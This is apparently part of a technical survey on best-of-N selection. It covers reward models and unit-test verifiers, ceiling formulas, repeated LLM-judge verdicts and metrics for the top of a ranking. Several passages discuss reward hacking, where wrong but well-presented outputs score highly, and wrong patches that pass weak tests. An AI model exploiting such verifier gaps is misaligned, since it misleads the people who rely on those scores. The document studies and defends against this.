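Cobbe and colleagues' phrase "adversarial solutions" might suggest strange text that happens to trigger a high score. On MBPP+, Gui and colleagues found nothing of the kind. They compared the wrong programs at the top of the six bad rankings with the other wrong programs, and the high-scoring ones looked more professional:

- They were about 13% longer, typically by three lines.
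- They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it does.
- They came with explanatory text outside the code more often, by 13 percentage points.
- They were less likely, also by 13 points, to include examples or checks.

These reward models seem to favour well-presented programs, whether or not the programs work. A tidy, well-explained program can still fail a test. The missing examples may matter too, since an example makes a mistake easier to spot. But these are correlations, and nobody edited the programs to see which features changed the score.

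As a check on their method, Gui and colleagues also tested a crude scorer based on verbosity. The responses it ranked highest were worse than average on all five tasks, including the four where no learned reward model had this problem.

The answers behind Tulu 3's failure on MATH-500 were quite different. When it scored answers without the question, the top 1% were about 3% shorter than the rest and had fewer equations. They were also less likely, by 2.6 percentage points, to put the final answer in a box, whereas with the question included they were more likely to do so, by 8.4 points. The grading program looked for a boxed answer, so some of these solutions may have counted as wrong because of how they ended and not because of the mathematics. (The comparison covers all top-scoring answers, right and wrong.)

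### Why the two 2026 studies give different impressions

Yano and colleagues write that reward hacking may occur frequently in practice, while Gui and colleagues call failures at the top rare. They disagree partly because they count different things. Yano and colleagues base their judgement on score distributions and a subset of problems, while Gui and colleagues use accuracy averaged over a whole task. That average can rise while accuracy falls on many problems, as long as accuracy rises by more on the others. Their results also differ for averages over a single task. Some of Yano and colleagues' curves for mathematics fall, although their tabulated averages over all pairs rise throughout. Gui and colleagues found no supported downturn in mathematics with normal input, but they count a fall only if it passes a statistical test, whereas Yano and colleagues describe the shape of their curves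 without one.

Average selected accuracy is the right measure for choosing a single N for a whole benchmark. It is less useful to a user with one hard problem, who can't tell whether more candidates will help with that problem.

The studies also differ in their range of N. Errors in the top 0.01% of a ranking can lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points at N = 32 and 2.5 points at N = 256, but by up to 56 points at N = 8,192. Gui and colleagues' pools were too small to reveal such errors. Yano and colleagues' pools were large enough to show their effect on average accuracy, but at the largest N the result for each problem depends on only a few stored candidates.

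Many of the problems in the larger study were also hard for their generators, with an average accuracy of only about 33% even at N = 32. Low base accuracy makes a wrong answer at the top more likely, so a stronger generator would probably show fewer downturns on individual problems in the same tasks. The generators in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would solve most of these problems on the first attempt, but people now use best-of-N on much harder ones, so it is unclear whether downturns have become rarer in practice.

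The choice of reward models adds to the contrast. Those in the PPE survey are no newer than the benchmark, and several ranked programs worse than chance. Yano and colleagues picked theirs from the top of a 2025 leaderboard. Only one reward model appears in both studies, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3, and its results are consistent across them. In one study, its scores varied more among correct answers than wrong ones on MATH, and more among wrong answers on GSM8K. In the other, it was the only one of four reward models whose accuracy on MATH was still at its highest at N = 256, while on GSM8K its accuracy peaked at N = 24 and then fell by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points.

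## What happens when the verifier can only pass or fail an answer?

Unit tests usually score a program as pass or fail. When several candidates pass, best-of-N has to pick one of them at random, so the accuracy of the selected program stops rising once at least one candidate is almost certain to pass.

### The pass/fail ceiling

Suppose that a correct candidate for some problem passes with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A random candidate then passes with probability s = πt + (1 − π)f. By the precision formula given earlier, a randomly chosen passing candidate is correct with probability

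ceiling = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If nothing passes, best-of-N picks at random among the failures. When t = 1 these are all wrong, so

selected accuracy = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For tests that accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.05), this gives:

| Base accuracy π | N = 10 | N = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
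| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the last row, a hundred candidates include a correct one 63% of the time, but best-of-100 returns a correct one only 17% of the time. The ceiling is the large-N limit derived earlier for graded scores, because the ROC curve has slope t/f at the origin. If t > f, the curve is concave, so accuracy never falls as N grows.

AUROC for a pass/fail verifier is (1 + t − f)/2. It depends on the difference between t and f, while the ceiling depends on their ratio:

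| t | f | AUROC | Ceiling at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.17 |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.49 |
| 0.951 | 0.001 | 0.975 | 0.91 |

The third verifier rejects one correct answer in twenty, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* points out that a verifier with many candidates can miss some correct ones and still choose well if its approvals are reliable.

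### Ties among graded scores

The formula also covers verifiers with more than two grades, if t and f are the shares of correct and wrong candidates that get the top grade. Even a fine scale can produce many ties. Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100, with four replies to each of 5,000 prompts (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*). The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave the same score to both replies in 66.5% of pairs, and for 99% of prompts at least two replies shared the top score. Choosing by score captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

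When the judge directly compared two replies that it had scored equally but that had different reference labels, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time.

Counting passed tests has a similar problem. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of issues, but selection by generated tests levelled off at 43.7%. For most issues, fewer than one test in five distinguished the top-ranked correct attempts from the wrong ones. A trained model that read each attempt without running the code did about as well, at 42.8%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 51.0%. The researchers kept the attempts that the model ranked highest and added its probability of correctness to the test count. Because the probability was between 0 and 1, it could break ties but not outweigh a whole test.

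### What hidden tests revealed

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a small original set of tests and a much larger extended set (HumanEval+ and MBPP+). The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded them down to integers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

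The generators ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to weaker models such as Code Llama and Cohere's Command family. Each wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. Models with lower accuracy on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and the relationship was close to linear. For many of the weaker models, accuracy among passing programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples would let them match GPT-4o using the original tests.

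Under the ceiling formula, a weaker model's lower π would mean that more of its passing programs were wrong, even if f were identical for every model. Stroebl and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. That may be true, but to show that weaker models make mistakes that are harder to catch, one would have to compare f across models.

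The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. It was stronger among tasks where under 90% of passing programs were correct. These made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks the researchers analysed.

The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, with more violations of the prompt's naming and commenting rules. By contrast, the high-scoring wrong programs that Gui and colleagues examined looked more professional than other wrong programs. The two findings use different comparison groups, and they also involve different verifiers. Good presentation can raise a reward model's score, but it doesn't affect whether a program passes a unit test.

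### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A system that stops at the first passing program can return no answer if none passes. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, no answer a reward of 0 and a wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts on HumanEval+ was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

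The reward falls because the system starts giving wrong answers to problems it would otherwise have left unanswered. This is different from a drop in selected accuracy. With no penalty for wrong answers, another attempt can only add correct ones.

For a single problem with known π, t and f, there is no best finite number of attempts. If the penalty is c, accepting a passing program has positive expected value when the ceiling is above c/(1 + c), whether the program came from the first attempt or the hundredth. With c = 4, the ceiling must be above 0.8, which requires a base accuracy above about 17% for the tests with t = 1 and f = 0.05.

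A finite best number arises because the system doesn't know how hard the problem is, and each failed attempt is evidence that it is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. On 58% of tasks its base accuracy is 0.87, and on the other 42% it is 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The ceiling is then 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Working through the attempts one by one gives:

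| Attempt | Tasks that get a correct answer | Tasks that get a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| All later ones | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The system finishes most of the easy tasks on its first attempt. From the third attempt onwards, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and new answers are more often wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

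Hard problems are therefore worse affected, because they have fewer correct candidates for the same rate of false passes and because people draw the most samples for them. Among real generators, though, the share of wrong answers rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could use many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

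### Asking the judge again

Tests normally give the same verdict every time, but a language model judge may not. Asking it for a yes or no 15 times and averaging the answers creates 16 possible scores instead of two. Whether this raises the precision of the top group depends on how often the judge approves each candidate and how one combines the verdicts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example with π = 0.4 and a judge, called judge A below, that always approves 90% of correct answers and never approves the other 10%. For 60% of wrong answers, the judge has a 75% chance of approving the answer each time it checks. For the other wrong answers, the chance is 5%. If a majority of verdicts decides whether an answer passes, then with enough verdicts per answer, all the wrong answers in the 75% group pass, and precision falls.

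Best-of-N can also pick the candidate with the highest average over repeated pass/fail verdicts. With enough candidates, at least one passes every time, so only candidates that pass every time can win. A wrong answer that the judge passes three times out of four seldom passes 15 times in a row.

That can also go wrong. Suppose judge B approves each correct answer 90% of the time, because it occasionally sees a fault that isn't there. It approves most wrong answers 20% of the time, but 2% of them fool it every time. With π = 0.5, the precision of the top group is:

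| Verdicts per candidate | Judge A, majority | Judge A, highest average | Judge B, highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

A few extra verdicts help judge B by removing wrong answers that passed once by chance from the top group. With 51 verdicts, hardly any correct answer passes every time, and the top group consists mostly of wrong answers that the judge always passes. Averaging removes random error but not consistent error, as Kwok and colleagues and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) both point out.

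Extra verdicts have sometimes helped a great deal in practice. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 solutions per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, only one of the 200 solutions was correct. Its verdicts averaged 0.98, while those for the highest-scoring wrong answer averaged 0.76. A single round of verdicts could have left dozens of wrong solutions tied with the correct one. The method, which settles near-ties by comparing solutions directly, solved 8 of 15 AIME problems, compared with 4 for majority voting.

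Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 verdicts reduced their judge's ties from 26.7% to 5.5% of comparisons. But breaking ties also creates new mistakes. On one pair of attempts, a judge with a five-point scale tied 88 times out of 100 and was right the other 12. Using the judge's probabilities for each grade instead removed the ties, but the judge was then right 69 times and wrong 31. This was still better than breaking the ties at random, which would have been right about 56 times.

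Other experiments found little or no benefit. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) set a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct solutions to university-level competition problems. It caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions with 16 verdicts per solution and 39.7% with 64. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting was basically ineffective for checking proofs, and that rejecting a proof if any round finds an error worked better. The paper's explanation is that a judge often overlooks an error but rarely invents one. When a single rejection is enough to fail an answer, extra rounds don't make Judge A reject more correct answers, because it always rejects the same 10% of them. Judge B wrongly rejects a new random 10% each time, so it rejects more correct answers with every extra round.

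### Stricter tests

Better tests can raise the ceiling by lowering f. A program has to pass every test, so adding tests can never let more wrong programs through. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the effect on 300 programming problems, where generated tests reduced the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. If correct programs still pass, this raises the ceiling from 57% to 84% at π = 0.1, and from 11% to 32% at π = 0.01.

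Tests in real software projects are often too weak to catch every wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 7.8% of the patches counted as passing failed when the researchers ran all the developers' existing tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used generated tests and a corrected results parser to find 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that had been counted as passing.

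In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected about 20% of the patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The drop was similar on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so hard tasks don't necessarily have strict tests.

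These percentages are shares of passing patches, so they measure precision, not f. The estimates also rise as more effort goes into finding mistakes, so it is risky to treat any of them as final. The problem is smaller where the tests were thorough from the start. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that LeetCode's full hidden tests rejected only 4 of 216 repaired programs that had passed a benchmark's tests.

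Better tests also improve selection. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which candidate programs disagree, then chose the program that most often gave the most common output. This method uses voting rather than a pass/fail check, but it also depends on how well the inputs separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On the hard problems in one benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 9.9% of the time. Choosing from 64 candidates raised this to 24.7% with randomly generated inputs and 44.0% with the trained model's inputs.

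The main risk of stricter tests is that they reject correct programs. In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), generated tests raised precision but kept only 47.9% to 72.8% of correct patches. Such tests can still help best-of-N, since halving t doesn't lower the ceiling if f falls by more than half. But if a test rejects every correct approach the generator is likely to take, t is zero on that problem and more samples can't help. In *SWE-ABS*, the new tests for 53 of the 500 issues at first required details specific to the reference solution, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

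## Which metrics measure the top of the ranking, and how are they estimated?

Many fields rank a long list and then use only the first few entries. A security analyst can investigate only a limited number of alerts a day, and a laboratory tests only the compounds that a computer model ranks highest. These fields have developed many metrics for the top of a ranking. Nearly all of them have a cutoff or another setting that controls how much of the ranking counts, and for best-of-N that setting has to match N.

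### Top precision and its variants

Top precision is the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring fraction x of the candidates for a problem. It doesn't depend on the order within that fraction or on anything below it.

The right cutoff for a given N follows from where the runner-up lands. Suppose that a fraction x of all the answers the generator might write would outscore the runner-up. The winner is equally likely to be any of these, so its chance of being correct is the top precision at x, written P(x). Averaging over the runner-up's possible positions gives

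selected accuracy = ∫₀¹ P(x) · N(N − 1) · x(1 − x)^(N−2) dx.

The runner-up's most likely position is x = 1/(N − 1), and its average position is x = 2/(N + 1). Top-1% or top-2% precision therefore suits N = 100, and top-10% or top-20% precision suits N = 10.

For the three verifiers of the worked example, top-1% precision is 100%, 0% and 0%, and selected accuracy at N = 100 is 100%, 37% and 37%. With a cutoff of 10%, top precision is 100%, 90% and 90%. These values are close to the selected accuracies at N = 10 (98%, 89% and 90%), but they don't show that the second and third verifiers drop to 37% at N = 100.

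In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend precision at a fixed cutoff when people know in advance how many items they will accept, and AUROC or the area under the precision–recall curve when they don't. Best-of-N accepts exactly one answer out of N, and the user chooses N, so precision at a fixed cutoff is appropriate.

Gui and colleagues define tail excess as top precision minus base accuracy, so a negative value means that the top of the ranking is worse than a random pick. The three verifiers have tail excesses of +50, −50 and −50 points in the top 1%, and +50, +42 and +42 points in the top eighth, which Gui and colleagues used for pools of 32 answers. They match the top eighth to N of about 8, so a positive value there does not guarantee a positive value at N = 100.

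Drug screening uses a ratio, the enrichment factor, instead of a difference. *Computational evaluation and benchmark study of 342 crystallographic holo-structures of SARS-CoV-2 Mpro* defines it as the share of active compounds in the top fraction divided by their share in the whole collection. *Prodrug-ML* calls values of 5 to 20 significant and values of 40 or more extremely high. These cutoffs don't carry over to verifiers, because the enrichment factor can never exceed 1/π. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, even a perfect verifier scores only 2. If π is 0.01, an enrichment factor of 40 still means that 60% of the top answers are wrong.

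Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a similar ratio for reward models, called RETA, in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 grade 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. RETA is the average grade of the responses that a reward model ranks in its top fraction η, divided by the average grade of all responses to that prompt. For the top quarter, ten reward models scored between 1.03 and 1.06, and choosing by GPT-4's own grades scored 1.18.

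Dividing works well when grades vary little between prompts, but with right-or-wrong labels it can distort an average over problems. A problem with π = 0.01 and a top precision of 0.5 contributes a ratio of 50, as much as 25 problems with π = 0.5 and perfect rankings. Tail excess avoids this because each problem contributes a value between −1 and 1.

The choice of η can also change which of two models scores better. Chen and colleagues trained one reward model that averages five outputs and another with a single output. The five-output model was generally better for η of 1/32 and above, and worse below that. By the runner-up rule, this threshold corresponds to an N of roughly 30 to 60.

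### The ROC curve near its origin

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the height of the ROC curve at one small value of F. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) report in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that antivirus makers use this metric and that experts in the field tolerate false positive rates of about one in 10,000 or less.

For best-of-N, the tolerable false-positive rate shrinks as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a bound for systems that pick at random among the accepted candidates. If the threshold accepts a share f of wrong answers, the system's success rate is at most N·f below that of a verifier that accepts the same share of correct answers and no wrong ones. For this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points at N = 100, f must be at most 0.0005, or one wrong answer in 2,000.

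This metric uses a single point on the curve, so a small change in F can change the result a lot. At F = 0.01, the three verifiers accept 60%, 0% and 0% of correct answers. At F = 0.02, they accept 61%, 63% and 100%, so Verifier 3 moves from joint last to first.

Partial AUROC is less abrupt. It is the area under the ROC curve up to F = α, divided by α to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1, the three verifiers get 0.62, 0.52 and 0.80, which is the wrong order for N = 100. Verifier 3 ranks badly only over the first fifth of the range, and its perfect ranking over the rest more than makes up for it. Verifier 1 scores highest only if α is below about 0.05. With π = 0.5, a hundred candidates include about 50 wrong ones, and the highest-scoring of these lies on average at F = 0.02. Setting α to that value gives 0.60, 0 and 0.

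Flores and colleagues object that partial areas have no clear interpretation in terms of decisions. The objection also applies when partial AUROC is used to assess best-of-N selection, because partial AUROC weights every F up to α equally and gives no weight to higher values, while the weights in best-of-N decrease gradually.

Škvára and colleagues also define a version of AUROC that divides the height of the curve by F before integrating, so every tenfold range of F carries the same weight, however close it is to the origin. Verifier 1's curve starts at height 0.6, so its integral is infinite. In a finite sample, the result depends on the number of wrong answers.

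### One correct answer against many wrong ones

A natural extension of AUROC asks how often a random correct answer outscores all of M random wrong ones. The best of M wrong answers lies at false positive rate F with density M(1 − F)^(M−1), and a correct answer beats it with probability T(F). The extended measure is therefore

∫₀¹ T(F) · M(1 − F)^(M−1) dF.

At M = 1, this metric is ordinary AUROC. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses M = 3. Each item has one preferred response and three rejected ones, and the model succeeds only if it ranks the preferred one first. *RMGAP* describes this as stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single mistake fails the item.

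At M = 50, the three verifiers score 0.61, 0.23 and 0.36. Verifier 1 now leads, as it should for N = 100, but the scores are a poor guide to selected accuracy. Verifier 1 scores only 0.61, yet its selected accuracy is nearly 100%. This is because the measure uses a single correct answer, while best-of-100 at π = 0.5 has about 50 correct answers and needs only one of them to rank first.

Ignoring the other correct answers can also put verifiers in the wrong order. About five of ten candidates are wrong, and at M = 5 Verifiers 1, 2 and 3 score 0.67, 0.63 and 0.90. Verifier 3 scores well above Verifier 1, but Verifier 1 has the higher selected accuracy at N = 10.

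One-against-many AUROC is most useful for hard problems, where N candidates rarely include more than one correct answer. With M = N − 1, it equals the chance that the verifier picks the correct answer when only one candidate is correct.

### Weights that fade with rank

Average precision needs no cutoff. It is the mean of the precision values at each correct answer, where each value covers all answers from the top of the ranking down to that one. In the cookie example, the correct answers come second and third, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.58. Average precision also estimates the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate.

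Average precision has no setting for N, so it can't be right for every N. At π = 0.5, it gives the three verifiers 0.86, 0.80 and 0.92. Unlike AUROC, it separates Verifiers 1 and 2, but it still puts Verifier 3 first. Its value also changes with base accuracy, as Škvára and colleagues warn. With the same ROC curves and π = 0.01, the scores are 0.61, 0.09 and 0.19. A few wrong answers at the top lower average precision more when few correct answers rank below them.

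Drug researchers call the need to find active compounds near the top of the list "early recognition". Truchon and Bayly examined metrics for it in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) and proposed BEDROC, the Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC. The enrichment factor does not depend on the order of compounds within the top fraction, and *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* gives this as the reason for BEDROC. BEDROC gives each active compound a weight of e^(−αx), where x is the fraction of the list ranked above it. It then adds up the weights and rescales the total so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

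The setting α controls how quickly the weights decrease down the list. With α = 20, a common choice, the top 8% of the list gets 80% of the weight. *Prodrug-ML* also reports results for α = 50 and α = 80.

BEDROC is almost a best-of-N measure. In best-of-N, a candidate with a fraction x of the candidates ranked above it has weight proportional to (1 − x)^(N−1). For large N this is close to e^(−(N−1)x), which is BEDROC's weight e^(−αx) with α = N − 1, so an α of 20 corresponds to N = 21. BEDROC's rescaling divides by the best achievable total, which corresponds to pass@N, so BEDROC with α = N − 1 is roughly the share of pass@N that the verifier achieves. The three verifiers score 1.00, 0.82 and 0.82 with α = 20, and 1.00, 0.37 and 0.37 with α = 99.

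*Structure-Based Virtual Screening* cites an objection by Nicholls that drug screening doesn't need such metrics. He argues that the ROC curve is sufficient because AUROC and BEDROC correlate in screening simulations. This argument fails for a verifier like Verifier 3, whose defect is only at the top of the ranking, but it may hold if such verifiers are rare.

*Predictiveness curves in virtual screening* plots the probability that a compound is active against the quantile of its score. This is similar to the accuracy-by-rank curve Q(u), with active compounds in place of correct answers.

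### The best-of-N curve itself

The most direct measure is selected accuracy at each N. It needs no separate cutoff and takes account of base accuracy automatically. PPE, the benchmark behind Gui and colleagues' survey, reports it for N up to 32. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, reduce each curve to three numbers:

- The maximum is the highest accuracy at any N. The three verifiers reach 1.00, 0.89 and 0.93. This assumes that the user knows where to stop, so it hides most of the harm from a later fall.
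- The end score is accuracy at N = 32, which is 1.00, 0.72 and 0.72.
- The error against the truth is the squared difference between the selected answer's correctness and the best available, averaged over N from 1 to 32. With right-or-wrong labels, this equals the average gap between pass@N and selected accuracy.

The first and last of these combine results from many values of N, so they are less useful to someone who has already chosen N.

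A system that can decline to answer also needs an estimate of how likely its selected answer is to be correct. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports two measures of how good these estimates are, using only the selected answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the verifier's predicted probability and the answer's correctness. Calibration error groups answers by predicted probability and compares each group's average probability with its accuracy. Rescaling the verifier's scores changes both measures but not selected accuracy.

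For the three verifiers, with π = 0.5, the metrics compare as follows:

| Metric | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average precision | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Precision in the top 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision in the top 1% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial AUROC up to F = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUROC up to F = 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
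| One correct answer against 5 wrong | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| One correct answer against 50 wrong | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| BEDROC, α = 20 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BEDROC, α = 99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **Selected accuracy, N = 10** | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| **Selected accuracy, N = 100** | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At N = 100, selecting a verifier by partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 0.1 leads to the same bad choice as selecting by AUROC, even though partial AUROC is called a "top of the ranking" metric.

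### Estimating the curve from a labelled pool

One way to measure selected accuracy is to sample N candidates, pick a winner, check it, and repeat many times. It is much cheaper to sample K answers to each problem once, label them all, and have the verifier score them. This labelled pool gives an estimate for every N up to K, and it can be used to test any number of verifiers without new labels. Chen and colleagues' 25,600 GPT-4 grades cost $199.

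Rank the K answers to one problem from lowest score to highest, and let c_j be 1 if the answer at rank j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Now consider every possible set of N answers from the pool. There are C(K, N) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The answer at rank j wins in the sets that contain it and N − 1 of the j − 1 answers below it, and there are C(j − 1, N − 1) of these. The average accuracy over all sets is therefore

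estimated accuracy = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed over j from N to K.

The estimate is unbiased because any N of the K independent draws are also independent draws. It also avoids the extra noise from simulating a limited number of sets.

This approach dates back to at least *WebGPT* (2021), which applied it to a model that answers questions using a web browser. *WebGPT* used scores from a second reward model instead of correctness labels, and trained that model on separate data to account for overoptimization of the first. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for right-or-wrong labels and uses 128 candidates per problem to estimate best-of-64.

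The five cookie answers form a small pool. From lowest score to highest, their labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

| | E (wrong) | D (wrong) | C (correct) | B (correct) | A (wrong) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at N = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| N = 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| N = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| N = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
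| N = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC for this pool is 0.67, and selected accuracy peaks at N = 2. At N = K, selected accuracy for any single pool is either zero or 100%, depending on whether the top-ranked answer is correct, so this curve isn't evidence of a real downturn. The estimates become informative only when averaged over many problems.

With large pools, C(K, N) becomes too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. For example, C(10,000, 5,000) has 3,009 digits. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels common factors to write each weight as a product of simple fractions. Equivalently, one can start with weight N/K for the top answer and work down, multiplying by (j − N)/(j − 1) to get from rank j to rank j − 1. In the table's second row, this gives 0.4, then 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, then 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

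### Ties and confidence intervals

Hosseini and colleagues' formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. Gui and colleagues allow for ties by replacing the labels of tied answers with their average, which gives the same result as breaking ties at random. If A and B had tied for first place in the cookie pool, their labels would both become 0.5, and the estimates for N = 1 to 5 would be 0.4, 0.55, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5. A program that always returns the first of the tied answers would instead give 0 or 1 at N = 5, depending on the order of the answers in the file.

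Ties can occur even when a reward model outputs decimals. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored its scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and on average only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool were distinct, depending on the configuration. In Gui and colleagues' PPE data, the typical pair of a reward model and a task had at least one tie in 73% of prompts. Only 7% of prompts had a tie across the boundary of the top four, so ties had little effect on tail excess. All six negative values stayed negative under 200 random tie-breaks.

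Confidence intervals should come from resampling problems rather than individual answers, because answers to the same problem share its difficulty and often the same mistakes. Treating 256 such answers as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Gui and colleagues draw problems at random with replacement, keep each problem's whole pool of answers together, and recompute the curve. They repeat this 2,000 times and look at how much the results vary. To compare two verifiers, it helps to score the same pools with both and resample the difference, because chance variation in the answers then affects both alike.

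### How large a pool the top needs

At high N, only a few answers in a pool of 256 have much effect on the estimate. At N = K/2, the top-ranked answer has a weight of one half, the next about a quarter, and the next about an eighth. A standard measure of effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 2K/N − 1 answers per problem when N is large. For K = 256, that is about 15 answers at N = 32, three at N = 128 and one at N = 256. Hosseini and colleagues' best-of-64 estimates from 128 candidates also have an effective sample size of about three answers per problem.

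Using more problems can compensate for this if the aim is to estimate a benchmark average. In Gui and colleagues' MATH-500 pools, the 95% interval for the Tulu 3 reward model's tail excess in the top 1% ran from 3.4 to 7.3 points. That interval is narrow enough to show that the top is better than average, but too wide to separate two verifiers that differ by a point.

Chen and colleagues consider the best-of-N curve too unstable to serve as a metric because the curve for the best response looks very different from the curve for the second-best. They got steadier results by averaging over the top quarter of responses. But a verifier with a defect at the very top would produce the same difference between the curves, so it may not be noise. The steadier metric also measures something different. By the runner-up rule, the top quarter suits an N of about 5 to 7, and their curves show three reward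 models getting worse as η approaches zero.

The cutoff for top precision is also uncertain when estimated from a finite pool, because the top quarter of a small pool only roughly matches the top quarter of everything the generator might write. Chen and colleagues therefore resample smaller sets from the pool, with sizes between 3K^(2/3) and 5K^(2/3), and average the results. For K = 256, the sets contain about 120 to 200 responses.

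A pool of K answers can't support a reliable estimate of accuracy for N above K. The formula stops at N = K because it needs N different answers. Drawing with replacement removes this limit but adds no information. For the cookie pool, it would give an accuracy of practically zero at N = 1,000, since nearly every draw would include A. That estimate depends only on A's label, not on the 995 answers that nobody sampled.

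Adding problems doesn't solve this either. With 500 problems and 100 answers each, about 50 of the 50,000 answers belong to the top 0.1% of their problem's ranking. But a pool of 100 locates each answer only to within about one percentage point, so we can't tell which answers those are. We therefore couldn't separate a defect in the top 0.1% from the sound answers ranked near it.

### Errors in the correctness labels

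Suppose the 1% of candidates that Verifier 3 ranks highest are actually correct, but written in an unusual form that the grading program doesn't recognise. Fixing the labels would raise Verifier 3's AUROC only from 0.98 to 1.00, but it would raise its selected accuracy at N = 100 from 37% to 100%.

The opposite error makes a verifier look too good. If the hidden tests and the verifier both miss a certain kind of bug, programs with that bug will rank high and count as correct. Measured top precision could then be close to 100% even if many of the top answers are wrong.

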